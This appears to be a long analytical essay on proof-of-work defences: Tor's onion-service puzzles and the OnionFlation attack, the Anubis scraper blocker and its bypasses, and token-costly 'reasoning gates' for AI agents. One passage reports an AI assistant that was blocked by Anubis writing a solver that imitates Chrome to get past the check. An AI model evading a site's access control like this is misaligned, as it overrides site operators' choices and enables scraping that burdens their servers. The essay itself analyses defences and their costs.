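Equi-X is also meant to minimize attackers' hardware advantage. The Tor Project's *Onion service proof-of-work* explains that every new seed produces a different hash function, built from operations that ordinary 64-bit processors do well. A custom chip would therefore have to include something much like an ordinary processor. Like Equihash, Equi-X also takes memory to solve. Solving it earns no money, unlike Bitcoin mining, so cryptocurrency miners have no reason to develop chips for it.

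One Equi-X solution takes a roughly fixed amount of work, so Tor adjusts the difficulty by changing how many solutions a client has to find. The client hashes each solution to get a number R between 0 and 2^32 − 1, then multiplies R by an effort E that the client has chosen. The solution counts only if the product is at most 2^32 − 1. The chance of that is about 1/E, so the client needs about E solutions on average. An effort of 101 therefore takes 1 percent more work than an effort of 100, whereas each increase in Hashcash's difficulty doubles the work. Clients have to choose E before they start, because otherwise they could claim a high effort whenever they happened to find a very small R.

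This design still puts some honest users at a disadvantage. By the FAQ's estimate, Equi-X runs 10 to 40 times slower on processors that aren't 64-bit, and a hard puzzle can take so long that the connection fails. A popular news article can also cause congestion without any attacker, and then the readers with the slowest devices can't get in.

### Does it keep sites reachable?

The best evidence that the defence helps comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They set up their own onion service on the live Tor network, flooded it for 24 hours using 30 processor cores, and measured how long a standard desktop took to connect during the flood. Most attempts without puzzles failed to connect within the 90 seconds Tor Browser allows. With puzzles, connecting took only a few seconds longer than usual.

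An attack from thirty cores is small, although it made the unprotected service unusable. Kadianakis and colleagues hoped to stop a lone attacker or a botnet of about 500 computers, which they thought would cost $400. Without additional defences, they didn't expect to stop a botnet of 100,000 computers, which they thought would cost about $36,000.

Reports from operators are few and mostly negative. In the discussion under the Tor Project's *Proof of Work (PoW) defense for Onion Service is released*, one operator described an attack of about 3,000 page requests a second. Visitors could not reach the onion address while puzzles were on. Turning them off made the address reachable, but the web server behind it crashed. Tor's staff suggested adjusting the settings, and the operator later ran into what looked like a bug in Tor. Puzzles may also have been the wrong defence here, because Tor requires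 work to open a connection but not to request pages over it.

Another participant called the design "fundamentally flawed" because the service still has to process requests without a solution. A staff member replied that the developers had considered rejecting such requests, but had expected the changes in effort to regulate the queue. He thought the attack happening at the time was probably exploiting an unrelated bug.

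These are anecdotes from the first months, and operators whose sites stayed up had little reason to write. According to the FAQ, attacks that never happened are very hard to measure, and operators can't safely publish detailed figures about their services. Some operators evidently think the defence is worth having. Lee and colleagues list the CIA's onion site among its users, and SecureDrop's *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface* explains that new SecureDrop sites have it on by default.

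### Making everyone else's puzzle harder

In Wang and Reiter's auction, each client finds out quickly whether its bid was high enough. A Tor client may wait up to 90 seconds before giving up, because the service can't tell it that its request failed. Tor's specification says that clients should retry with more effort, but notes that the current software doesn't do this reliably. In practice, nearly everyone uses the suggested effort, so whoever controls that number determines how much work nearly every visitor has to do.

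The designers knew this was a risk. Kadianakis and colleagues list driving up the suggested effort among the attacks they wanted to prevent, and a participant in the tor-dev mailing list discussion *A First Take at PoW Over Introduction Circuits* warned that attackers could manipulate the proposed calculation.

Lee and colleagues showed that attackers could do this with very few resources. Their attack, OnionFlation, sends a limited amount of traffic in patterns that the difficulty rule counts as serious congestion. The service then advertises a very high effort to everyone, even though it has plenty of spare capacity.

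They tested it against their own service on the live network. In one version, the suggested effort rose from 0 to 27,636. Tor's software never attempts more than 10,000, so visitors solved puzzles at that maximum. A desktop computer took more than 30 seconds on average to connect, and about 10 percent of its attempts failed. A mid-range phone and an older one took more than 90 seconds on average, so many of their attempts timed out. Lee and colleagues used only one device of each type and caution against precise comparisons, but all three became much slower.

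| Method | One-off cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flooding with hard puzzles | none | $478.90 |
| OnionFlation, first version | $1.20 | $0.10 |
| OnionFlation, second version | $2.80 | $0.10 |

These prices assume the attacker rents computers from Amazon. Over a day, the first version would cost about $3.60, and plain flooding would cost almost $11,500.

The figure for plain flooding corresponds to about 5,000 rented machines. Dividing 5,000 by Tor's limit of 250 requests a second gives 20 seconds of work per puzzle, which fits the extra wait on the desktop. But an attacker with a botnet doesn't pay Amazon's prices. If stolen computers were as fast as the rented ones, 5,000 of them would cost about $4.50 an hour, using the earlier estimate of 2.16 cents a day each in lost mining income. That would deter few people who wanted to shut down a site.

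### Repairing the difficulty rule

Small changes to the rule didn't help much. Lee and colleagues estimated that combining four changes would raise the attack's cost to only $25.90, plus 50 cents an hour. They argue that the problem is a trade-off. Reacting strongly to a short burst of requests protects the service if the burst is the start of a real flood, but it also lets an attacker use short bursts to raise the effort required of everyone. If the rule ignores short bursts, the service is open to them.

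They also give a proof. Let α be the fraction of a five-minute period during which the attacker floods the service, and let β(α) be the next suggested effort divided by the effort in the attacker's own puzzles. β can't exceed some maximum γ. They define resistance to flooding as the area under the curve β(α) for α from 0 to 1, and resistance to inflation as the area between the curve and γ. The two areas always add up to γ, so increasing one reduces the other. This follows directly from their definitions, so the proof adds little to the informal argument. It also doesn't rule out a compromise between the two.

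Their proposed repair is such a compromise. The service uses its average load over the whole period instead of particular signs of congestion, so a short burst has little effect. To set the suggested effort, it multiplies the average effort of the requests it handled by the actual request rate divided by the target rate. Raising the effort above 10,000 would cost an attacker $383.10 an hour, or 80 percent of the cost of plain flooding. Operators could make the rule more or less sensitive. When Lee and colleagues repeated their attacks unchanged, the suggested effort stayed at zero. Under plain flooding, visitors waited only slightly longer than with the old rule.

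Lee and colleagues reported the weakness to Tor's developers in August 2024. *Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, April 2025) acknowledged that attackers could use the defence itself to deny service, and proposed a different new rule. Its main principle is that a request should have the same effect on the suggested effort whenever it arrives. The service would also count any effort above 10,000 as 10,000. At present, an attacker can modify the software to exceed that limit and get ahead of every ordinary visitor.

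Tor doesn't seem to have adopted either repair. Its specification still described the old rule in June 2026, and *tor daemon Changelog*, a summary of Tor's releases from March to mid-November 2026, mentions no change to it. A 2025 release did prepare for other types of puzzle, though, according to the Tor Project's *Tor stable 0.4.8.18 and alpha 0.4.9.3-alpha*. The denial-of-service defences Tor added in October 2026 limit how many directory requests a client can make over one connection path, and don't involve puzzles.

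### Who sets the price?

Any server that sets one difficulty for everyone according to its total load has a version of this problem, though Tor's slow, public announcements made it worse. In the simulation by Green and colleagues, a single attacker with a graphics card kept such a server so busy that honest clients had to solve hard puzzles. A better rule for setting difficulty can make the attacker do a fair share of the work, but an attacker willing to do that work can still raise the difficulty for everyone else, because visitors have to offer more work than the attacker to get in.

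Puzzles also burden visitors more than attackers. At the rates charged for plain flooding, solving a maximum-effort puzzle costs about a twentieth of a cent in rented computing. No visitor would mind that cost, but many would object to waiting half a minute, and some phones can't finish in time. The attacker can spread the work over thousands of machines and doesn't care how long any single puzzle takes.

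Setting a separate difficulty for each client, as Green and colleagues' better designs did, avoids this problem only if attackers can't easily pose as new clients. Tor's relays, unlike onion services, see the addresses of the computers that connect to them, and they limit connections by address. Until November 2026, they counted every address separately under IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. A single IPv6 network can have an enormous number of addresses, so an attacker could keep switching addresses and never reach the limit. The relays now count all the addresses in such a network as one client.

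## Have puzzles kept AI scrapers off websites?

A scraper that requests enough pages can stop a website from working, as a denial-of-service attack does, even if its operator only means to copy the content. People using the catalogue of Duke University Libraries make about one request a second, but the library counted more than 40 a second when bots had made the catalogue unusable. *Anubis* (2026), a post on the blog Ramblings of a Tampa engineer, describes a hobby site with video game statistics that went from 50,000 requests a day to over four million. Site owners usually blame companies that collect text for AI models, but many of the bots disguise themselves, so nobody can be sure who runs them.

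In January 2025, the software developer Xe Iaso announced Anubis in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*. The program makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before it can open a website. By July, people had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. Its users included UNESCO, the Linux desktop project GNOME and the video software project FFmpeg. The latest version, 1.28.2, came out on 23 October 2026.

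Open-source projects had particular reasons to adopt Anubis. A site that hosts program code can have a page for every version of every file, and the server has to build many of these pages on request. Kevin Fenzi, a system administrator at Fedora, explains in the December 2025 discussion *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them* that scrapers were requesting pages that needed database lookups or freshly compressed archives. He was also reluctant to use a commercial filter such as Cloudflare's, because Fedora prefers free software. Most site owners don't have that objection, and the project's own page, Techaro's *Anubis*, calls the tool "a bit of a nuclear response" and tells them that Cloudflare will probably be enough.

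### How Anubis works

Iaso's announcement describes the original procedure.

1. Anubis reads the User-Agent, a line in each request that names the visitor's software. Nearly all browsers include the word "Mozilla" in it, and so do most scrapers, because they want to pass for browsers. Anubis lets through any request without that word.
2. If the request includes the word but no valid pass, Anubis sends back a page containing a puzzle and a script to solve it. The script is in JavaScript, the language that browsers run.
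3. The browser solves the puzzle, which works like a Hashcash stamp but uses SHA-256.
4. Anubis checks the answer and issues a signed pass, which the browser stores as a cookie and sends with every later request. The pass is valid for a week.

The difficulty is the number of hexadecimal digits that must be zero, and each digit is four bits. Difficulty 4 requires 16 zero bits, which takes 65,536 tries on average, and each step up multiplies the work by 16. Iaso first set the default to 5, which makes the puzzle as hard as an ordinary Hashcash stamp. By August 2025 the default was 4.

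Techaro later added a scoring system that lets operators give suspicious requests a harder challenge. This resembles Gardner-Stephen's proposal to require puzzles only for mail that looks like spam. The same release, version 1.20.0, added a challenge called metarefresh, which needs no JavaScript or hashing. The page makes the browser load another page after a short delay.

Iaso has given two explanations of what Anubis is for. The page that visitors see while they wait, for example AK Press' *Making sure you're not a bot!*, says the work is negligible for one person but adds up for a scraper that visits many pages. It also calls the puzzle a placeholder until the developers get better at recognising automated browsers. Writing for Tigris Data, Iaso instead describes Anubis as checking that software claiming to be a browser acts like one. Only the first explanation depends on how much computation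 the puzzle requires.

### Six minutes of computing for a week's access

In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* how much computing a scraper would need to solve the puzzles. The Anubis software had 11,508 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and he assumed that each star represented one website using it. A scraper would need 11,508 × 2^16 tries to get a pass for every site. He measured about 2^21 tries a second on Google's smallest virtual server, which is free. At that speed, each puzzle would take 1/32 of a second, and a scraper could get a week's access to all 11,508 sites in about six minutes.

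Ormandy also wrote a short program that solved a puzzle from the Linux kernel's mailing list archive in 0.017 seconds. He then found that he could submit the same solution the next day and get a new pass. Hashcash prevents this by recording used stamps. Anubis had no working equivalent until Ormandy reported the problem and Iaso fixed it within minutes.

The number of stars is a poor measure of how many sites use Anubis, but the exact number hardly matters. Even if a million sites used it, a scraper would need less than nine hours a week to get passes for all of them.

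A better objection is that many real scrapers, unlike Ormandy's, don't keep their passes. They send each request from a different address and start again without a pass. If every page needed a new solution, a million pages would take 31,250 seconds, again just under nine hours. A Hacker News commenter puts the full cost of a server's processor core at about one cent an hour, so a million pages would cost about 9 cents. That is far less than even Storm's pharmacy spam brought in, which was about $8 per million emails.

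Other participants in that discussion argued that the pass is useful because a server can count how many requests arrive with each one and slow down the heaviest users. One of them wasn't sure whether Anubis counted requests this way, but thought it could. To avoid being recognised, a scraper would have to keep discarding its pass and solving new puzzles. The count for each pass is the per-client record that worked best in the simulations by Green and colleagues. But a new pass takes only 1/32 of a second to earn, so a scraper could replace its pass every hundred pages, stay below most limits, and pay about a tenth of a cent per million pages.

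### The gap between browsers and native code

A visitor's browser solves the puzzle with a script, but a scraper can solve it faster with native code, which is compiled to run directly on the processor. In July 2026, Farid Zakaria estimated in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* that a browser makes half a million tries a second and a native program makes 50 million. At those rates, a difficulty 4 puzzle takes 130 milliseconds in a browser and 1.3 milliseconds in native code.

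The table extends his estimates and Ormandy's measurement to harder puzzles. The last column uses Ormandy's slower rate and a price of one cent per hour.

| Difficulty | Average tries | Browser (Zakaria) | Native code (Zakaria) | Free cloud server (Ormandy) | Cost of a million solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 1.3 milliseconds | 31 milliseconds | 9 cents |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 seconds | 21 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds | $1.39 |
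| 6 | 16,777,216 | 34 seconds | 0.34 seconds | 8 seconds | $22 |

Zakaria calls his numbers rough, and the hundredfold gap may be too large. Ormandy's solver made 47,224 tries in 0.017 seconds, or just under three million a second, which is only about six times Zakaria's browser rate. A graphics card would widen the gap again, but even a sixfold gap favours scrapers. People also wait longer than the times in the table. Zakaria thinks a difficulty 4 puzzle feels like one to five seconds, because the browser has to load the puzzle page and then reload the real one, as well as solve the puzzle.

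### What operators measured

Several operators report that Anubis greatly reduced their traffic, although at these prices it should have done almost nothing. When GNOME put it in front of its code-hosting site in March 2025, only 2,690 of 84,056 requests (3.2 percent) passed the challenge, according to figures from GNOME's administrator that cm0002 quotes in *Open Source devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic*. Duke's websites became much faster. In the forum discussion *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an operator of the Finnish journal platform Journal.fi reports that traffic fell 60 to 70 percent over a few months, with no complaints from blocked visitors.

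These are reports from individual operators, without any comparison group. GNOME's figure counts requests, so a bot that failed a thousand times counts a thousand times, and some of the failures may have been people who gave up waiting. The lack of complaints at Journal.fi is weak evidence too, since someone who can't open an article may just leave. (Fewer bots also caused an unexpected problem there. Some funders judge journals by their visitor numbers, and the journals now have to explain why theirs have dropped.)

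Still, a fall that large is hard to dismiss, and the amount of computation the puzzle requires can't explain it. Most of the bots probably disappeared because they couldn't run the script. A simple scraper downloads the text of a page and looks for links in it. It has no JavaScript engine, so it never starts the puzzle. Iaso made this point in the original announcement, and Duke gives the same reason for its results. A participant in *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?*, a discussion of Ormandy's article, argued that Anubis was only meant to stop such low-effort crawlers.

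A scraper's owner who doesn't write a special solver for Anubis has to run a full browser for each visit, which probably costs more than solving the puzzle. If loading a page keeps one processor core busy for two seconds, a million pages cost about $5.56. Solving a difficulty 4 puzzle for every page in the same browser adds 36 cents to that total.

A challenge without any hashing might therefore exclude much the same bots. Metarefresh is one such challenge, and another program, Go-away, can also test visitors without making them run a script. DeVault (2025) explains in *You cannot have our user's data* that the code-hosting site SourceHut put Anubis in front of parts of its service in April 2025. SourceHut had switched to Go-away by August, according to Andy (2025) in *Re: Anubis for Debian Server?*, though Andy didn't know how well the replacement was working. Nobody seems to have compared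 challenges with and without hashing on the same traffic, which would show how much the hashing contributes.

### When scrapers run the script

A defence that relies on bots being simple stops working once their owners improve them. This was part of the reason Jonathan Corbet, the editor of the Linux news site LWN, had not adopted Anubis. He wrote in brennen's thread *ai bot traffic* that he had always expected scrapers to add code to solve the challenges once Anubis got in their way, since their operators had little reason to care about processor time.

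On 15 August 2025 Codeberg, a code-hosting site based in Berlin, posted, "It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges." The site had become very slow. *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* reports that some of the bots came from networks operated by Huawei. Codeberg already had a list of blocked networks, but a configuration mistake kept the list from covering the pages behind Anubis. The crawling stopped once Codeberg fixed the mistake. Codeberg still credited Anubis with protecting the site for many months.

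Blocking networks doesn't help against scrapers that use home connections. Fenzi wrote that Anubis had "pretty much stopped" the mainstream scrapers running on known cloud services, but that another kind was arriving from hundreds of thousands of home IP addresses. He suspected that the makers of a free browser plugin got permission in the small print to use people's browsers, then sold that access to scraping companies. If so, the plugin users' computers solve the puzzles for the scraper, as a botnet's computers would for a spammer, although the plugin users have technically agreed to it.

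Other operators discussing the problem thought the home connections only pass on traffic and a central server solves the puzzles, which would work just as well.

Some bots avoid the puzzle altogether. In August 2026 Magnus Viernickel, who maintains the code-hosting site for the main compiler of the Haskell programming language, found that a flood of requests was getting past Anubis under the name "Lightpanda". Anubis had a rule against that bot, but it missed the requests because it spelled the name "LightPanda". In about a day of logs, the requests came from 1.4 million addresses. Blocking the name reduced the load drastically. Making each address solve a puzzle would have made little difference, since Ormandy's free server could have solved all 1.4 million puzzles in about 12 hours.

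Writing a solver now takes little skill, as Zakaria's case shows. While working on a change to the Linux kernel, he asked his AI assistant to read a discussion in the kernel's mailing list archive. Anubis blocked the request, so the assistant wrote a program called anubis-fetch. It solves the puzzle in native code, imitates the way Chrome sets up encrypted connections, and starts a real browser if that fails. Zakaria then published the program for anyone to use.

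He concludes that the adversary Anubis targets can easily defeat it. That slightly overstates the case, because an assistant fetching one discussion for one person puts hardly any load on a server. But a scraper can use the same program for a million pages. In early 2025, a scraper's owner needed a programmer to get past Anubis and had little reason to bother because few websites used it, but now the owner only needs to ask an AI model.

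### Who else gets locked out?

Some human visitors can't run the script either. Iaso acknowledged from the beginning that Anubis would shut out people who disable JavaScript or cookies, use text-only browsers, or have computers too old for a modern browser. Tor Browser's safest setting disables JavaScript, so it fails too, according to Archiveteam's *Anubis*. Metarefresh helps these visitors only on sites whose operators have chosen it. Most screen readers work through an ordinary browser, which can solve the puzzle, although Zakaria lists them among the software that is shut out.

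Archiveteam, a group of volunteers who save copies of websites, also had a bot that was given a puzzle it could not solve, because the bot's name contained "Mozilla". Renaming it after curl, a common download tool, let it through without solving a puzzle, although some websites refuse visitors with that name.

Waiting times vary widely among people who can run the script. In *Placing GitLab behind Anubis*, Gamari (2025) reports that the puzzle on freedesktop.org, a site for Linux desktop software, took less than a second on a laptop. Fudzilla reported that some phone users waited about two minutes on GNOME's site. Part of the difference is luck, as with Hashcash stamps, and the rest comes from slow devices and from operators who raise the difficulty.

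Zakaria estimates that if people around the world solve ten million of these puzzles a day, at two seconds each, they collectively spend about 230 years waiting every year. He calls this a regressive tax, because people with the weakest devices wait longest, while a scraper can reuse one pass for thousands of pages. Nobody has published the actual number of puzzles solved, so the total could be ten times smaller or larger.

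### Would a better puzzle help?

If an operator makes the puzzles harder because bots are solving them, the site can become too slow for most people. Ryabitsev-Prime, who administers the Linux kernel's servers, found evidence that bots were solving puzzles at difficulty 5. At difficulty 6, he wrote, only extremely patient people could use the site. Anubis has no setting between the two, whereas Tor can raise the effort its puzzles require by 1 percent at a time.

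One person replied that a puzzle on the kernel's site had once taken his laptop more than three minutes. At the browser speed Zakaria assumed, only about one difficulty 6 puzzle in 200 should take that long, so the laptop's browser was probably much slower.

In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced in September 2026 that the next version of Anubis would offer a different puzzle, based on argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory. Operators have to switch it on. Iaso expects it to defeat people who ask an AI model to write a graphics-card solver for them. The puzzle also runs in WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers execute compiled code at close to native speed, so it should narrow the gap in solving speed between visitors and scrapers. *I hate compilers* describes how Anubis will translate the code into slower JavaScript for people who have disabled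 WebAssembly. Checking a solution will also take more computing resources, as it did with the early memory puzzles for email.

Suppose this works perfectly, so that a scraper's processor is no faster than a visitor's, and that visitors accept a two-second wait. A million solutions would then take the scraper two million seconds of computing and cost about $5.56, which is 60 times the cost at Ormandy's rate. But visitors who accept that wait once a week would not accept it on every page, so each solution has to cover many pages. If a scraper uses each solution for a hundred pages, the cost falls back to about 6 cents per million pages.

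A participant in the discussion of Ormandy's article argued on these grounds that no level of difficulty could work, since any puzzle hard enough to deter scrapers would delay people too much. The arithmetic supports this for scrapers that can run the script. As with Tor's puzzles, the wait is a much greater burden on visitors than the computing is on those the puzzle is meant to deter.

GNOME announced that the puzzles set by Anubis had produced good results, but that it would move to filtering by Fastly, a company that delivers web traffic and sponsors the project. GNOME has since switched Anubis off. Fastly filters requests before they reach GNOME's servers, and visitors whose requests pass don't have to solve a puzzle.

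## Can a puzzle charge the language model itself?

A hash puzzle uses up processor time, which costs a scraper or an AI agent very little. The expensive part of an agent is its language model. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and a model has to produce tokens to work anything out. In September 2025, Kumar and colleagues proposed making agents solve "reasoning gates", word puzzles that take a model thousands of tokens.

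### What became of CAPTCHAs

Websites already had puzzles that tested intelligence rather than computing power. CAPTCHAs, such as a line of distorted letters or a grid of street photographs, use problems that are easy for people but hard for computers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *aCAPTCHA* how AI became able to solve first the letter puzzles and then the picture puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile therefore check a visitor's browser and behaviour for signs of automation instead of relying on such problems.

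The older tests are now cheap to get past. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial solving services, from an industry that uses both software and human workers. The services passed every test that sets a visible challenge, at prices from $0.10 to $5 per thousand solves. They passed reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no challenge, only 23 percent of the time on average. But AI agents could get past it by using an ordinary copy of Chrome with an established Google account, after which it added no measurable cost to each attempt.

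AI models can't solve every CAPTCHA on their own. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites results from 2025 in which the best agents solved about 40 percent of a varied set, far fewer than people did. Newer models may do better, and an attacker whose model fails can still pay a service to solve the CAPTCHA.

A CAPTCHA therefore now acts as a small charge of $100 to $5,000 per million solved. Solving a million Anubis puzzles on a cheap server costs only 9 cents, but people find CAPTCHAs annoying, and an agent that works only with text can't see the pictures.

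### Four requirements

Kumar and colleagues wanted a puzzle that meets four requirements:

- **Asymmetry:** the website can make and check the puzzle cheaply, but solving it is expensive.
- **Scalability:** the website can produce billions of different puzzles at a low running cost.
- **Robustness:** attackers can't take a shortcut, such as a web search or hired workers, and the puzzle doesn't open a new way to attack the server.
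- **Compatibility:** the website can adjust the difficulty, and agents that have small models and handle only text can still get in.

Hash puzzles meet most of these requirements, but attackers with graphics cards or botnets can solve them easily. Kumar and colleagues also object that some agents can't run the necessary software. This limitation matters less now that an AI assistant can write its own solver, as Zakaria's did.

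They rejected several kinds of text puzzle too. To check the answer to a programming task, the server has to run code written by a stranger. Ordinary programs can solve logic puzzles, and a web search can answer trivia questions. Neither method works on hard science questions, but people have to write them, and one well-known set, Humanity's Last Exam, needed nearly a thousand experts.

### A word hidden in clues

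Their own design resembles a rebus, a puzzle that spells out a word with pictures, but it uses written clues. Each clue has an answer, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. Kumar and colleagues give this easy example:

| Clue | Answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient epic that recounts the siege of Troy | Iliad | I |
| Term describing the layering of social classes | stratification | S |
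| Simplest geometric figure, a straight unbroken path | line | L |
| Immersive qualitative research method used by anthropologists | ethnography | E |
| Discipline devoted to studying human society | sociology | S |

The solution is "isles". Someone who doesn't know the word "ethnography" can still guess the solution from the other four letters. Harder puzzles have longer words and vaguer clues. The medium example, "majordomos", begins with a clue about the central component that directs a computer's operations. Most people would answer "processor" or "CPU", but the answer needs an M, so the solver has to go back and try something like "microprocessor".

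The website prepares its puzzles in advance and then uses them to screen visitors:

1. A language model writes sample puzzles, and several other models try to solve them. A puzzle counts as easy if all of them succeed, and as hard if only the best one does.
2. The model receives these samples along with randomly chosen words and subjects, and writes a large number of new puzzles. Random choice keeps it from using its favourite words again and again.
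3. Another model checks that each puzzle has a solution, and the website stores it.
4. When an agent asks for access, the website sends it a set number of puzzles and lets it in if it solves enough of them. Checking an answer only means comparing two pieces of text.

Some of the puzzles are flawed. The older model GPT-4o produced unsolvable puzzles 46% of the time, compared with 4% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model (one that writes out its working at length before it answers), and none for the stronger o3. Even the sample puzzle that Kumar and colleagues include in their instructions to the solving model spells "PECKAGE", when the intended word was presumably "package". One of its clues describes a build-up of fluid in the body, and the natural answer is "edema".

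### Where the 46,000 tokens go

o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle from the hardest set, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used 46,000 to solve it. Kumar and colleagues put the ratio of solving tokens to writing tokens at 9.2. The ratio averaged 6.4 across the reasoning models they tested, or about 31,000 tokens per solution. For models that don't reason at length, a puzzle took 430 tokens to write and up to 2,800 to solve.

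The project's website labels these counts as tokens used until the model gets the answer right, so they seem to include failed attempts. A single attempt uses far fewer tokens. On the sample puzzles, o3-mini used about 6,300 tokens per attempt on easy puzzles and 6,800 on hard ones, but its success rate fell from 84 percent to zero. o3 used 5,800 tokens per attempt on the hard puzzles and solved 30 percent of them, or about 19,000 tokens per correct answer.

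Harder puzzles therefore cost more mainly because models fail more often. Solving a hash puzzle also takes many failed attempts, but even a slow computer will eventually find a solution. A model that doesn't know enough or can't follow the clues may never solve a hard rebus, however many tokens its owner pays for. This makes it difficult to make puzzles expensive for attackers without shutting out honest agents that use small models, which the fourth requirement was meant to protect.

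Kumar and colleagues also tested complete agents on a gated website and on a server that agents reach through a text interface. Agents running o3 and o3-mini got in on all ten attempts in both settings, taking between two and a half and five minutes on the website and 17 to 30 seconds through the text interface. Those puzzles can't have required anything like 46,000 tokens, because a model would have had to write 2,700 tokens a second to finish in 17 seconds. The trial shows that agents can pass a gate, but it doesn't test puzzles with the highest token use.

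### What a gate costs in money

Kumar and colleagues counted tokens rather than dollars because prices partly reflect what companies charge to win customers, but attackers pay in dollars. The cheapest model on OpenAI's main price list, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.50 per million output tokens, so the puzzle's 46,000 tokens would cost 2.3 cents. One of the most capable models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, costs $40 per million, so the same puzzle would cost $1.84. These figures assume that both models would need as many tokens as DeepSeek R1 did.

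At 2.3 cents each, a million passes would cost $23,000. A hash puzzle can't impose that cost on an attacker without making ordinary users wait for days. The rented server with eight graphics cards makes between 6 and 11 trillion tries for 2.3 cents, and the desktop processor in Bai and colleagues' comparison would need three to five days to make as many. Language models narrow this gap because attackers and honest users can buy tokens from the same companies at the same prices. Most of today's botnets wouldn't help an attacker, because a hijacked video recorder can't run a capable language model. The attacker would have to steal graphics cards or other people's accounts with AI companies.

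But attackers can choose which model to use. An honest agent that runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and compares prices at 20 gated shops would spend $36.80 on puzzles, while a scraper could solve the same puzzles with GPT-6 Luna for 46 cents. This 80-fold difference resembles the hardware advantage in hash puzzles. A well-designed agent would also send its puzzles to a cheap model, but then the puzzles would cost only as much as running the cheap model, however expensive the agent's main model is.

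### Guessing can be cheaper than reasoning

Using a model that barely reasons and letting it try several times may take the fewest tokens per correct answer. Kumar and colleagues report how many tokens each model used per attempt at puzzles of mixed difficulty and how often it was right. Dividing tokens per attempt by the success rate gives the average number of tokens per correct answer, assuming that an agent can ask for another puzzle after failing.

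| Model | Tokens per attempt | Correct | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 400 | 37% | 1,100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 400 | 28% | 1,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,600 | 35% | 4,600 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,400 | 50% | 6,800 |
| o3 | 4,500 | 61% | 7,400 |
| o3-mini | 4,800 | 57% | 8,400 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5,000 | 37% | 13,500 |

GPT-4o was right as often as DeepSeek R1 but needed only a twelfth of the tokens. A website can make guessing less attractive by requiring several correct answers in a row, since GPT-4o has only about a 5 percent chance of getting three right. But GPT-4o would still need fewer tokens than o3 unless the site required at least five in a row. The site could also use only hard puzzles, which GPT-4o never solved in the sample set, but neither did o3-mini.

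Kumar and colleagues tried to improve four models that don't reason at length, either by showing them many solved puzzles or by training them further on such puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved at first, and how many percentage points each method added or took away.

| Model | Solved at first | Change with solved examples | Change with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
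| GPT-4o | 37% | +3 | −3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21% | +3 | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7% | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4% | +5 | +1 |

The gains matter for a weak model, even though they look small. Gemma would need about 11 attempts per correct answer instead of 25, although the examples also make every prompt longer. Further training did not consistently reduce the number of tokens. Nobody trained a reasoning model to solve the puzzles in fewer tokens, which is what an attacker facing a large bill would try. Kumar and colleagues say the effect of well-funded attackers remains unknown.

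### The website pays too

A 20-bit hash puzzle takes about a million times as much work to solve as to check, and setting it takes the server almost no work. Against an attacker with a 600-fold hardware advantage, the ratio is still more than a thousand.

A ratio of 9 gives the website a much smaller margin. If it used GPT-6 Luna to write its puzzles, the 4,900 tokens for each one would cost about a quarter of a cent, or $2,450 for a million puzzles. The total may be higher, because that figure may not include the cost of checking the puzzles with a model. If only a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.2 could write good enough puzzles, each would cost about 20 cents, and an attacker who solved them with GPT-6 Luna for 2.3 cents each would pay less than the website.

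The website also pays for every puzzle it sends out, while the attacker pays only for those it tries to solve. An attacker who wants to cause damage could request a million puzzles and ignore them all. If the site never used a puzzle twice, this would cost the site $2,450 and the attacker almost nothing.

Reusing puzzles spreads the cost of writing them over more requests, but attackers can save the answers. Suppose a site spends $245 writing 100,000 puzzles and uses them for ten million requests. An attacker who saves every answer pays to solve each puzzle once, for a total of $2,300, which is still about 9 times what the site spent. If attackers share their answers, this ratio falls further.

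Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles cost more to produce than they would like and that small websites would struggle to pay for them. They expect large companies, perhaps the AI companies themselves, to run gates as a service for other sites. They also acknowledge that gates waste energy on both sides. Like Dwork and Naor in 1992, they hope someone will find puzzles whose solutions are useful.

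### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have run these rebuses on the models of 2026. The closest is the October 2026 test by Xu and Li, but they wanted services built for agents to admit agents and keep out simple scripts. Their puzzle therefore has to be easy for a language model. Several hobby projects had already tried to screen out scripts with tasks such as hashing, but Xu and colleagues point out that a ten-line script can do those tasks without a language model.

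Xu and Li use reading comprehension instead. A program fills in a prepared text with random names and values to make a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then generates a question about it. In one example, the report describes laboratory tests of several substances and receptors, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher value on one measure. The correct receptor has a value of 8.35, and the other has 0.14. The program chose the values, so it already has the answer. Creating the question and checking the reply take about a third of a millisecond.

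Eight inexpensive models answered 96.5 percent of the questions correctly, with median times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. They used an average of 1,647 tokens per question, mostly in the report they had to read. Each model's average reply was between 9 and 308 tokens long. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made no mistakes. Running it cost about 0.03 cents per question at the off-peak prices in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), assuming seven yuan to the dollar.

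| What an attacker has to pass | Cost of a million passes |
|---|---|
| Anubis puzzle at difficulty 4, on a cheap server | $0.09 |
| Visible CAPTCHA, through a solving service | $100 to $5,000 |
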